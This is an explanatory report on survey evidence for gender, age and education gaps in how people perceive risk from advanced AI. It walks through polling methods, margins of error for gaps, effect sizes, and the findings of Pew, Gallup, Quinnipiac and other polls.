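# Gender, Age and Education Gaps in Perceived Risk from Advanced AI

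## What the surveys ask and how to tell whether a gap is real

Perceived risk from advanced AI is how dangerous people judge the technology to be, which may differ from how dangerous it is. A gender, age or education gap is the difference between two groups' answers to the same question, usually measured in percentage points. If 60% of women and 45% of men say they are concerned about AI, the gender gap on that question is 15 points.

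American pollsters have asked about AI often enough to reveal some patterns. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that women consistently view AI more negatively than men across its surveys. Differences by age and education are less settled and can shift with the question or the year. Before trying to explain a gap, it helps to check what respondents were asked and whether the gap is larger than sampling error alone would produce.

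### Four questions that sound alike

Most polls ask about worry in general. In June 2026, for example, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely American voters whether they were "more excited about growth in artificial intelligence or more concerned about the risks" (full tables in *AI Crosstabs*, 2026). A respondent can answer "concerned" while thinking of scams, job losses or schoolwork. Worry about extinction is about one specific outcome, as when the polling company YouGov asks Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. A likelihood judgment is an estimate of how probable that outcome is, which a person can make without feeling anything about it. Acceptance of replacement is the moral view that it would be good, or at least permissible, for AI to take humanity's place, and it involves no forecast.

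The answers of four invented people show how far these can come apart.

| | Worry about AI in general | Worry about extinction | Judged likelihood of extinction | Replacement acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Very worried | Not worried | Under 0.1% | No |
| Tomas | Not worried | Slightly worried | 10% | No |
| Ingrid | Somewhat worried | Very worried | 1% | No |
| Karl | Not worried | Not worried | 60% | Yes |

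Ruth runs a payroll office and expects software to take her job, but she thinks human extinction from AI sounds like science fiction. Tomas likes the AI tools he works with and rarely thinks about the risk, though he sees a one-in-ten chance that their successors will wipe out humanity. Ingrid finds a 1% chance of that intolerable. Karl expects machines to replace humanity and doesn't mind. On a question about general worry, Ruth is the most alarmed of the four and Karl is one of the least, but a question about the likelihood of extinction reverses their positions.

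People can think AI is likely to cause human extinction without treating it as an urgent political issue. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, while 6% named AI among their two top issues. The "don't care" in the title goes a little further than these results support, since a person can be frightened of AI and still put the price of food first.

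Respondents can read "how concerned are you that AI will end the human race" as asking either how much the prospect troubles them, given how likely they think it is, or how bad it would be. Ingrid, who puts the chance at 1%, answers "very concerned", and so might somebody who puts it at 40%. Politeness can also affect answers, because people treat survey questions as a kind of conversation, and "not at all concerned" about the end of humanity sounds callous even from someone who only means that it won't happen.

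If women choose "very concerned" ten percentage points more often than men, they may think extinction is more likely, they may give it the same odds but mind it more, or they may just be more willing to report a feeling. The concern question alone cannot separate these explanations, and even careful writers confuse them. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) cites a September 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The article restates this as 73% believing that such a risk exists, which may well be true, but the poll measured concern.

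The answer options also affect the results. Roser notes that 37% of Pew's respondents chose the middle option, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said more harm and 34% said more good. If one group chooses the middle option more often than another, adding or removing that option will change the gap between them even if nobody's opinion has changed.

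### From respondents to a crosstab

A crosstab is a table that splits a poll's answers by group. This is the AI Policy Institute's general question, split by gender:

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly excited | 8% | 3% |
| Somewhat excited | 16% | 11% |
| Totally neutral | 25% | 15% |
| Somewhat concerned | 24% | 21% |
| Mostly concerned | 23% | 44% |
| Not sure | 5% | 7% |

The AI Policy Institute's report on the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), combines the two "concerned" answers and reports 65% for women and 47% for men, a gap of 18 points. Men choose "somewhat concerned" slightly more often than women do, so the whole gap comes from the strongest answer, where women lead by 21 points.

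A gap in support can also reflect how many people answer "not sure". Women chose that answer more often than men on all 25 of the poll's AI questions. On government safety testing of AI models, 64% of men and 55% of women were in favour, while 22% of men and 23% of women were opposed. Nearly all of the nine-point gap in support comes from more women being undecided, so a headline saying that women are less keen on safety testing would be misleading.

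All of these percentages are weighted. Samples rarely match the population, so pollsters give more weight to answers from underrepresented groups and less to answers from overrepresented ones. The institute weighted by gender, race and ethnicity, education, age and 2024 presidential vote. About 18% of its respondents had not voted in 2024 or weren't sure; weighting reduced their share to 5%.

Weighting corrects only the totals that a pollster targets. Tufts University's *The issue with analyzing small groups in large-N surveys* points out that weights that make a whole sample representative do not necessarily do the same for its subgroups. Weighting for gender and age separately, for example, can leave the wrong share of women within each age group. The institute's poll has about the right share of women overall, but they make up only 41% of its 35-to-49-year-olds and 61% of those 65 and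 over.

How respondents got into the sample matters more than any of this. A probability panel recruits its members by random sampling, so nobody can volunteer to join. Pew draws addresses at random from a Postal Service file that covers 90% to 98% of the population, writes to each household and asks for the adult with the next birthday (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Methodology*, 2026). For the February 2026 survey on AI, 12% responded at the recruitment stage, 74% of those agreed to join, 40% of the joiners were still active, and 87% of the members Pew then approached answered. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%. If the other 97% think differently about technology in ways that age, education and so on don't capture, weighting will not correct the resulting bias.

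Everyone in an opt-in panel is a volunteer. The AI Policy Institute used opt-in panels from the company Cint. The risk is that some respondents click through surveys just for the reward. Mercer (2026) tested for such respondents in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, using a sample of 11,114 adults that also came from Cint. The survey included four trap questions, such as whether respondents used Fizzypress, a social network that does not exist, and whether they had visited the International Space Station. One in ten said they had visited the space station, and 18% answered "yes" to at least one trap question.

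These respondents are a worry for anyone measuring gaps because they are concentrated in certain groups. The share caught by the traps was 9 points higher among respondents who gave their gender as male than among those who gave it as female, and it was especially high among those who claimed to be 18 to 29. Mercer thinks this is because insincere respondents pretend to be young, not because young people are bad at surveys. Insincere respondents also favour options near the top of the list. Moving an answer to first place raised its share by an average of 9 points among men and 5 among women, and by 11 points among the under-30s and 3 among the over-65s.

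The institute's table lists "mostly excited" first. If respondents saw the options in that order, careless clicking would have inflated enthusiasm among men and young people, the groups that come out least concerned. This probably doesn't explain the whole gender gap, though the figures for the youngest voters are less reliable. Even on the pessimistic assumption that a quarter of the men and 15% of the women were bogus respondents, and that none of them chose a "concerned" answer, about 63% of the genuine men and 76% of the genuine women would be concerned, a gap of roughly 14 points. The institute also gave less weight to people who failed attention checks, and in Mercer's test, dropping those who failed the trap questions cut the average order effect from 7 points to 3.

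The AI Policy Institute also campaigns. It develops policy proposals and works with officials on them, and its executive director runs a separate lobbying non-profit. Slingshot, the public relations firm that managed its launch, describes it in *The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute* as a think tank "seeking to promote responsible AI regulations that mitigate catastrophic risk". The excited-or-concerned question is number 24 in the published tables, after thirteen others on AI that bring up bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the numbering follows the order of asking, respondents had just been reminded of these dangers. That is a reason to distrust the overall level of concern. It is a weaker reason to distrust the gap, because men and women were asked the same questions, though one group may have reacted more strongly to them.

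### The margin of error of a gap

Pollsters interview a sample, so their results will differ by chance from what the whole population would have answered. The margin of error describes how large that difference is likely to be. According to Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, a margin of 3 points usually means that if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within 3 points of the true figure.

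The margin in a poll's small print belongs to a single percentage from the whole sample. A gap has two percentages in it, each from fewer people and each with its own error, so its margin is larger:

margin of the gap = 1.96 × √( D × ( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ) )

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two groups' shares as decimals, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people interviewed in each. The factor 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95%. D is the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sampling design increase the variance of the estimates. It is 1 for a simple random sample.

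The institute interviewed 474 men and 533 women. With both shares near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25. With D at 1, the formula gives 1.96 × √(0.25/474 + 0.25/533) = 0.062, or 6.2 percentage points.

That is too generous, because the sample is weighted. When some answers count several times as much as others, the result is less precise than the number of respondents suggests. Langer Research's *MOE*, a guide and calculator from an American polling firm, estimates the design effect as 1 + L, where L is the square of the ratio of the weights' standard deviation to their mean. In its example, 1,000 interviews with a design effect of 1.5 are only as precise as 667 unweighted ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 points to 3.8. Langer Research adds that many published polls omit this adjustment and so understate their margins.

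The institute does seem to have included it. A simple random sample of 1,007 people would have a margin of 3.1 points, and the institute states 4.2. Since the margin grows with the square root of D, the implied design effect is (4.2 ÷ 3.09)², or about 1.85. The 1,007 interviews carry about as much information as 544 unweighted ones. Putting 1.85 into the formula raises the margin of the gender gap from 6.2 points to 8.4. (There is a shortcut: when two groups each make up about half the sample, the margin of the gap is double the stated margin.)

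The 18-point gender gap in concern is well above the 8.4-point margin of error for the difference. The true gap could plausibly be about 10 to 26 points, so the poll is good evidence that a gap exists among people like its respondents, but it does not estimate the gap's size precisely.

For age, the same calculation gives a margin of about 12 points between the 215 respondents aged 18 to 34 and the 282 aged 35 to 49. Concern was 41% in the younger band and 50% in the older, so the 9-point difference could easily be noise. Concern was 53% in the 50-to-64 band, and none of the differences among the three younger bands exceeds its margin. Voters 65 and over, at 73%, were at least 20 points above every other band, and this is the firm part of the finding. The institute describes concern as rising with age from 41% to 73%, which matches the percentages, but the differences among voters under 65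 are too small to confirm a rise within that group.

Pew publishes a margin of error for each group, with the design effect already included. The margin for a gap between two groups is the square root of the sum of their squared margins. In the February 2026 survey, the margins were 2.3 points for men and 2.1 for women, which gives about 3.1 for a gender gap. The margins were 4.3 points for adults under 30 and 3.0 for those 65 and over, so a gap between those groups must exceed about 5.2 points to be distinguished from sampling error.

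Crosstabs are least reliable for small groups. The institute's tables include a column for Hispanic voters based on 55 people. Pew Research Center does not publish estimates for a group with fewer than 100 interviews, or fewer than 50 after allowing for the weights. Claims that a gap has widened or narrowed are also unreliable, because they compare two gaps, each with its own error. Between two polls like the institute's, the gender gap would have to change by about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

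Every figure here from the institute's poll comes from volunteers. As Langer Research notes, the margin of error calculation requires a probability sample. With volunteers, it can still rule out gaps that are too small to take seriously, but it can't show that larger gaps are real, because it doesn't capture errors that come from how people were recruited. Roser left out opt-in polls altogether, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its probability panel the question, 3% agreed.

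### Large gaps and lucky ones

With enough interviews, almost any difference between groups exceeds the margin of error, so a real gap may still be trivial. Effect size describes how large the gap is. The common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual answers. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

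Scoring the institute's excited-or-concerned answers from 1 for "mostly excited" to 5 for "mostly concerned", and leaving out "not sure", gives men an average of about 3.4 and women about 4.0. The standard deviation is 1.2, so the gap is close to half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). That is fairly large for a demographic difference in opinion, but the two groups still overlap heavily. If one man and one woman are picked at random from the table, the woman is more concerned 52% of the time, the man is more concerned 25% of the time, and the rest of the time their answers match. On a yes-or-no question with opinion split almost evenly, a gap of ten percentage points is a d of 0.2. In Pew's survey, a gender gap of just over 3 points would pass the test for sampling error, but its d would be about 0.06, a difference hardly anyone would notice in daily life.

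Chance can also produce false gaps when a poll has many questions. At the 95% level, about one in twenty comparisons will show a gap where no real gap exists. Across the institute's 25 AI questions, comparing men and women would produce one or two false gaps on average. Adding the six possible pairs of age bands and the split between college graduates and everyone else brings the total to 200 comparisons and about ten expected false gaps, so a writer who searches the tables for a striking gap will probably find one even if none are real.

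The bluntest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 25 tests, 5% becomes 0.2%, and the gender gap needed for significance on the institute's poll rises from 8.4 points to about 13. The 18-point gap in concern is still significant. On another question, 68% of women and 58% of men preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation. That 10-point gap is above the original threshold but below the corrected one. It may still be real, since a strict correction rejects true gaps along with false ones, but it needs confirmation from a second poll. A gap that earlier surveys led researchers to expect deserves more trust than one noticed while scanning the results.

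The same tables show that the gender gap within a single poll can range from 18 points to 1 depending on the question, so it is risky to generalise from one item. The 1-point gap comes from an item saying that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI, which Congress should address. 84% of men and 83% of women agreed. However, the item combines two claims, and people readily agree with statements in agree-or-disagree questions.

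### Adjusting for other traits

Other differences between men and women, such as education or income, could explain a gender gap. Researchers adjust for these differences, usually with a regression, a statistical model that estimates how large the gap would be if men and women were alike in age, education, income or whatever else the model includes. Pew found that Asian Americans are more optimistic about AI than other groups, and the pattern persists when its researchers adjust for gender, age, income and education.

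Weighting does not separate the effect of gender from that of age, although people often assume it does. A well-weighted sample still has more older women than older men, because the population does. In the institute's poll, a larger share of women than men are over 65, and the over-65s are the most concerned, so some of the gender gap must be due to age. A rough calculation from the published group sizes suggests that age accounts for about 3 of the 18 points, so the rest needs another explanation.

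Adjusting for age is safe because worrying about AI cannot change a person's age. Adjusting for a trait on the causal path between group and opinion, however, can hide a real gap. In a hypothetical country, 60% of men and 40% of women use AI every day, and daily use reduces worry, so that 30% of daily users are worried compared with 70% of everyone else, regardless of gender. Overall, 46% of men and 54% of women are worried, an 8-point gap. Adjusting for daily use removes the gap, because men and women with the same habits are equally likely to worry. It would be wrong to conclude that there is no real gender gap, since women are still more likely than men to be worried. The adjustment shows only that the gap comes from the difference in daily use.

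If worry keeps people away from AI, then daily use is partly a result of the opinion under study, and adjusting for it removes some of the difference the researcher wanted to explain. A single survey cannot show whether worry reduces use or use reduces worry. An unadjusted gap is the overall difference between groups, while an adjusted gap is the difference between members of those groups who are alike in the respects adjusted for. Both can be worth reporting, and a report should make clear which one a figure shows.

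### A checklist for any reported gap

1. Read the exact wording. Is it about worry in general, worry about extinction, how likely extinction is, or whether replacement would be acceptable?
2. Look at all the answer options, including the middle one and "not sure", and at whatever respondents had to read beforehand.
3. Find out whether the sample came from a probability panel or from volunteers, and who paid for it.
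4. Get the number of people in each group and work out the margin for the gap. For two halves of a sample, double the stated margin, after checking that it includes the design effect.
5. Ask how many comparisons the author could have made, and whether another survey found the same gap.
6. Turn the gap into an effect size, or at least picture how much the two groups overlap.
7. If the figure is adjusted, list the traits in the model and ask of each whether it could be a cause of the worry, a step on the way to it, or a consequence.

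## The gender gap in general worry about AI

Pew's survey of February 2026 is the best recent measurement of the gap in the United States. It covers 5,119 adults from a probability panel, and the question doesn't steer them towards any particular danger. Pew asked whether AI's impact over the next 20 years would be positive, negative or equally both, for society and then for the respondent personally. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) gives the answers by gender:

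| Expected impact | Men | Women | Women minus men |
|---|---|---|---|
| On society: positive | 22% | 11% | −11 |
| On society: equally both | 30% | 31% | +1 |
| On society: negative | 36% | 43% | +7 |
| On society: not sure | 12% | 15% | +3 |
| On them personally: positive | 29% | 17% | −12 |
| On them personally: equally both | 27% | 27% | 0 |
| On them personally: negative | 27% | 33% | +6 |
| On them personally: not sure | 16% | 22% | +6 |

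The margin of error for a gender gap in this survey is about 3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences in positive and negative answers. Even among men, more expect AI to be bad for society than good for it, while men split about evenly on whether it will harm or benefit them personally. About twice as many women expect AI to harm them personally as expect it to benefit them.

Men and women differ more in optimism about AI than in pessimism. Men are twice as likely as women to expect a positive effect on society, while women are only about a fifth more likely than men to expect a negative one. On personal impact, the share of positive answers was 12 percentage points lower among women than among men. Women's shares of negative and "not sure" answers were each 6 points higher, so about half of the gap in positive answers reflects uncertainty rather than pessimism.

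Nobody knows how AI will have affected them by 2046, so answering "not sure" doesn't necessarily show ignorance. A man who answers "somewhat positive" may be no better informed than a woman who answers "not sure". Leaving out the unsure and scoring the other answers as −1, 0 and 1 gives an effect size of about 0.3 on both questions, somewhat above the conventional value for a small effect. If one man and one woman are picked at random from those with a view about society, the woman is more negative 39% of the time, the man is more negative 25% of the time, and they agree the rest of the time.

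The AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll found a larger effect, about 0.5, with the opposite pattern. The gap was 18 points in concern but only 10 in excitement, because men more often chose the neutral answer. One possible reason is that Pew asked people for a forecast, while the institute asked how they felt. A person can be concerned about the risks of AI and still expect things to turn out all right, so women may differ from men more in what they worry about than in what they predict. The comparison is loose because the polls differ in their samples and in what came before the question. Another Pew question, on the speed of AI development, doesn't fit this explanation very well. On that question, 68% of women and 58% of men said "too quickly", while 14% and 23% said "about the right pace". Respondents were giving a judgement rather than a feeling, yet the gaps in the two answers are nearly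 equal, at 10 and 9 points.

### Worries that men and women share

General questions leave open what people have in mind. In October 2025 the University of Maryland, Baltimore County polled 803 Maryland adults and asked those who had heard at least a little about AI how concerned they were about seven specific things. Grutzik (2025), in *Gender Differences in Concerns About Artificial Intelligence*, reports the shares who were "very" concerned:

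| Concern | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and automation replacing jobs | 67% | 50% | 17 |
| Education, critical thinking and learning | 72% | 56% | 16 |
| Environmental impact of data centres | 63% | 51% | 12 |
| Facial recognition in law enforcement | 54% | 43% | 11 |
| Decline in personal connections | 57% | 55% | 2 |
| Identity theft or impersonation | 84% | 82% | 2 |
| Misinformation and political propaganda | 84% | 87% | −3 |

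The stated margin of error is 3.5 points, the same as for a simple random sample of 803 people, so it doesn't seem to include a design effect. Doubling it gives a margin of 7 points for the gap between men and women, though 8 or 9 is probably more realistic. The gaps on jobs and education are well above that. The gaps on data centres and facial recognition are also above it, but only narrowly after allowing for seven comparisons. The bottom three gaps could all be zero, including the one where men's figure is higher.

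The gender gap narrows at the bottom of the table partly because 82% of men are already very concerned about identity theft, which leaves women little room to exceed them. But this can't be the whole explanation. If women's concern about identity theft exceeded men's by as many standard deviations as their concern about jobs does, about 91% of women would have been very concerned, and the gap would have been 9 points instead of 2. The gap is also 2 points for concern about personal connections, which is nowhere near the ceiling.

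Men in Maryland are as likely as women to say they are "very concerned" about AI fakery, so the gender gap on other items isn't simply due to men being less inclined to give that answer. The gap may depend on how AI is being used. Jobs, schools, policing and data centres all involve institutions using AI more or less as intended, whereas identity theft and propaganda require someone with bad intentions. However, the item on personal connections doesn't fit this explanation, and seven items from one state are limited evidence for a theory.

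Other surveys also differ on which worries men and women share. Pew Research Center's *Among AI experts, women are far more worried than men* reports a large gap among specialists over data misuse, bias and people getting inaccurate information from AI. The last of these is close to the misinformation item that produced no gap in Maryland. Lloyd's Register Foundation (2023), a British safety charity that runs a worldwide poll on risk, found women significantly more likely than men to be very concerned about companies misusing their personal data or somebody stealing it. The foundation suggests this may explain why women are less enthusiastic about AI. In Maryland, however, women were no more worried than men about identity theft, yet a gap on jobs still appeared.

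### Less hope in California

YouGov surveyed 1,601 Californians in June and July 2025 for Carnegie California, a programme of the Carnegie Endowment think tank. *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) reports that 27% of adults expected AI to make the state's economy better within three years and 31% expected it to make it worse, with 20% expecting no change and 22% saying they didn't know. *The Gender Trust Gap in AI* (George and Manalese, 2025) reports that 36% of men and 18% of women expected an improvement, the same two-to-one ratio as in Pew's question about society.

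Similar gaps appear in the rest of the survey. More men than women thought AI would support them as informed voters and citizens (41% to 25%) and supported compulsory AI education in schools (53% to 38%). Women were less interested in AI training at work, with 46% not too interested or not at all interested, compared with 31% of men. YouGov draws its respondents from a panel of volunteers. Its stated margin of error of 3.4 points implies a margin of nearly 7 points for a gap between men and women, and all three gaps are well above that.

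Nearly all the figures that George and Manalese give by gender measure optimism, support or interest. They don't report how many men and women expected the economy to get worse. Women answered "don't know" more often on nearly all the questions about the economy and work, which George and Manalese interpret as hesitancy or possibly a gap in knowledge. Some of the 18-point difference on the economy must therefore be uncertainty, not pessimism, but the published figures don't show how much. This could matter for explaining the gap, since Northeastern University's *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) describes research in which women were more sceptical only when the economic outcome was uncertain.

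Two organisations with an interest in workers report similar results. The *2025 California AI Compass* (2025), from the advocacy group TechEquity, describes gender as the biggest predictor of whether a Californian is excited or concerned about AI. Younger men, Orange County residents and "tech-savvy" adults were the only three groups more excited than concerned. JFF (2026), a non-profit focused on education and employment, found that 47% of men and 31% of women were optimistic about AI's impact on jobs.

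### The gap before chatbots

The gender gap in attitudes to AI predates ChatGPT. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published a report on American attitudes to AI. Its chapter GovAI's *General attitudes toward AI* found that 41% of respondents overall, and 35% of women, supported developing the technology. If about half of the respondents were women, about 47% of the men must have supported it. Zhang and Dafoe also ran a regression with 11 demographic variables, including age, education, income and programming experience. Gender still predicted support, so men's greater programming experience and higher incomes do not fully explain the gap.

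Just before the question about support, respondents read about five uses of AI, drawn from a list that included translation and diagnosing disease. The AI Policy Institute's questionnaire, by contrast, mentioned dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. Women were less favourable than men in both surveys, so it is hard to attribute the gap to what people read just before answering.

Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2017 Eurobarometer, the European Union's regular opinion survey, in which 54% of women and 67% of men viewed AI positively. In a US poll by Morning Consult that year, 44% of women and 30% of men thought AI was unsafe. These gaps of 13 and 14 points are in the same range as many recent ones, but they don't show that the gap has held steady, because few of these pollsters asked the same question.

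*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) is useful because it studied politics and included gender only as a control, along with age, income and education. Castelo and Ward asked 400 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to read about AI's benefits and two of its risks, unemployment and machines that might harm humans. The participants then rated from 0 to 100 how risky it was to rely on AI.

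With those traits and conservatism held constant, women rated the risk of medical AI about 11 points higher than men did. The gap was 10 points for driverless cars and 7 for AI in general, though the last estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2 to 12 points. Gender predicted perceived risk on all three questions. Conservatism predicted it for medical AI and driverless cars, but its effect on the general question was too small to distinguish from chance. The effect sizes for gender, calculated from the published regression tables, are between about 0.3 and 0.4, similar to the effect in Pew's far larger and better sample.

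### Other countries

The broadest comparison comes from Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2021* (2022), for which Gallup interviewed 125,911 people in 121 countries and territories. Gallup asked whether artificial intelligence, described as machines or robots that can "think and make decisions on their own", would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. More men than women said "mostly help" (42% compared with 35%), while similar shares said "mostly harm" (27% of men and 29% of women). Most of the gap in "mostly help" answers corresponds to the larger share of women who had no opinion or didn't know (33%, compared with 28% of men).

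Women around the world were less hopeful about AI than men in 2021, but barely more likely to predict harm. This is a more extreme form of the American pattern, and respondents were again making a forecast. Among people with an opinion, about 61% of men and 55% of women expected AI to help. Large populations dominate the global figure, so it is a poor guide to any single country. Local conditions can also produce a gap that has little to do with AI. In Afghanistan, 54% of men and 34% of women said they would feel safe in a driverless car, one of the widest gender gaps in the world on that question. The foundation attributes this gap to social norms that keep many Afghan women from driving alone.

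Pew's 25-country survey of early 2025 asked whether people felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The British gap was large, with 47% of women and 32% of men mainly concerned. It is less clear how common the gap is elsewhere. Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025) write in the overview of *How People Around the World View AI* that women are more likely to be mainly concerned in "many countries", but the detailed chapter, Pew Research Center's *Concern and excitement about AI*, has "some countries". Pew did not detect a gap in every country, and the chapter doesn't name the exceptions.

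Some of the countries where Pew found no significant gender gap probably have a small one. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 people in 24 countries, an average of about 1,180 per country. With samples of that size, the estimated gap between men and women has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, even before any design effect. If women in a country really were 5 points more concerned than men, a survey of that size would more often than not find no significant difference.

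The clearest evidence against a general gender gap comes from Turkey. In *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, Uğur and Dursun (2025) surveyed 1,151 adults on nine scales, including general anxiety about AI, fear of losing jobs to it and discomfort in dealing with it directly. After a Holm–Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, men and women did not differ reliably in general AI anxiety or in anxiety about jobs, the item with the widest gap in Maryland. Small gender differences (a d of about 0.2) remained on three other scales, including discomfort in dealing with AI directly.

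Uğur and Dursun found no gender gap in worry among more than a thousand respondents, but this is weak evidence that Turkish women are no more worried than Turkish men. They recruited through mailing lists, social media and paper forms handed out in schools and community settings, so the sample doesn't represent the country. Some answers may also be unreliable. 58% of respondents were recorded as single and 66% as having children, which means that at least two in five of the single people were parents. Many may have been divorced or widowed, but careless answering could produce the same pattern, and it would make any gap look smaller.

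### Whether published studies exaggerate the gap

Researchers find it easier to publish a difference than the lack of one. If ten teams each compare men and women and only the three that find a gap report it, readers will overestimate the gap. Small studies are especially prone to this problem. *Gender differences in artificial intelligence* (Russo, Romano and colleagues, 2025) found more anxiety about AI among women in an online sample of 335 adults. In a sample that size, a gap has to reach a d of about 0.21 to be statistically significant. If the true gap were 0.1, any study of this size that found a significant gap in the expected direction would report at least twice the true gap.

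Researchers' expectations may add to the problem. *Attitudes towards AI*, a study of attitudes and personality, hypothesizes that women hold more negative attitudes than men. Stating this before collecting data is good practice, but it also shows that the gap had become the expected result. A researcher who doesn't find the gap may suspect the sample before doubting the gap itself. Multi-part questionnaires also let researchers choose which scores to report. According to *Tool, Threat, Tutor, Talk, and Trend*, a study of college students and ChatGPT, men tend to have more positive overall scores on attitude scales, but differences on individual dimensions are not always significant.

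Publication bias is unlikely to have created the gap, because much of the best evidence didn't need a journal's acceptance to be published. Pew publishes its tables by gender whatever they show, and so did the AI Policy Institute, including a question with a gap of 1 point. Castelo and Ward's paper would have been just as publishable if gender had made no difference. Their estimate from 400 people is also not much larger than Pew's from 5,119. It probably would be if small studies were published only when they found large gaps.

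The selection of individual questions is the more serious concern. A survey may contain dozens of items, and an article about the gender gap will naturally focus on those that show one. George and Manalese, for instance, support the claim that women use AI less by reporting that 26% of men and 21% of women used digital tools to find information about health services. The question doesn't mention AI, at least as they describe it, and the 5-point gap is smaller than the comparison's margin of error of nearly 6 points. Grutzik's table is more informative in this respect because it includes all seven items, even those where men and women gave nearly the same answers.

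## How worry varies by age and by education

Women were less favourable to AI than men in polls from 2017, and they still are. Differences by age and education have been less stable. As recently as 2024, researchers generally expected older and less educated people to be the most wary. *Attitudes towards AI* summarises earlier studies that support this expectation and suggests that older people may be apprehensive because they understand AI less or have less access to it. In its final sample of 298 Americans, all from Mechanical Turk, younger people held more positive views.

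The expectation about age was right for the United States in 2024. By 2026 it was mostly out of date.

### When each age group became worried

Since 2021 Pew has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the shares who were more concerned:

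| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

In 2021 concern rose steadily with age, and by 2024 it was 20 points higher in the oldest group than in the youngest. In June 2026 the gap was only 4 points, which is within sampling error. That survey had 3,488 respondents, about two-thirds as many as Pew's February survey, so its margins of error should be about a fifth wider, or roughly 5 points for adults under 30, a little under 4 for those 65 and over, and 6 for the gap between the two.

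For people over 30, nearly all of the increase came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age band that year, including the youngest. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 may be the reason, though the timing alone can't prove it.

Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose among adults under 50 and fell among older adults. Among those under 30, it fell by 3 points in the first year, which could be noise, and then rose by 8 points in each of the next two years. It rose by only 3 points over the whole period among people aged 30 to 49, and fell by 2 among those 65 and over. Concern fell most among people aged 50 to 64, by 12 points, nearly as much as it rose among those under 30. In the 50-to-64 group, the share choosing the middle answer grew from about a third to about 45%, while the share who were more excited than concerned only went from 7% to 8%.

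Young adults became less enthusiastic as their concern grew. The share who were more excited than concerned fell from a quarter in 2021 to 11% in 2026, which is still higher than the 4% among people over 65.

The national figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026 because the rise among the young roughly cancelled out the fall among people in their fifties and early sixties.

The AI Policy Institute's poll, also from June 2026, still shows the old pattern, with voters 65 and over far more concerned than the youngest voters. It differs from Pew's poll in age bands, answer options and the population covered, but the disagreement most likely comes from the institute's use of volunteers, whose answers are least reliable in the youngest group. Pew's probability panel is the better guide to young adults' views.

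### Did young people change the most?

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also reports a sharp rise in worry among young adults. In this annual survey, conducted with Bentley University, respondents say whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share of adults under 30 who said "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The 11-point rise from 2025 to 2026 was the largest in any age group. Young adults were 10 points below the national figure in 2023 and 8 points above it in 2026.

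Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly also fell, from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. Among all adults, the share with at least some trust fell less, from 31% to 27%.

In Gallup's survey, the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 before returning to 39%, while concern in Pew's survey hardly moved over the same years. The two questions evidently don't measure quite the same thing, which makes the surveys' agreement about young adults more persuasive.

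Quinnipiac's polls give a less dramatic picture. The university asked adults in spring 2025 and again in spring 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives. The share of Gen Z adults (born from 1997 onwards) who expected more harm rose from 42% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025) to 55% (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). It also rose from 40% to 52% among millennials, from 42% to 57% among Generation X (then aged about 45 to 61), and from 51% to 58% among baby boomers.

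On Quinnipiac's question, age groups under about 60 all became more negative about AI by a similar amount, ending up nearly as negative as the boomers. Gen Z stands out only for losing more optimism. Its share expecting more good than harm fell by 11 points, compared with 4 among millennials and 7 among Generation X. These comparisons are rough. If a sixth of each sample belonged to Gen Z, a change in that group would need to exceed about 11 points to rule out chance. The national figure has since levelled off, at 53% in September, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

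### The most worried group depends on the question

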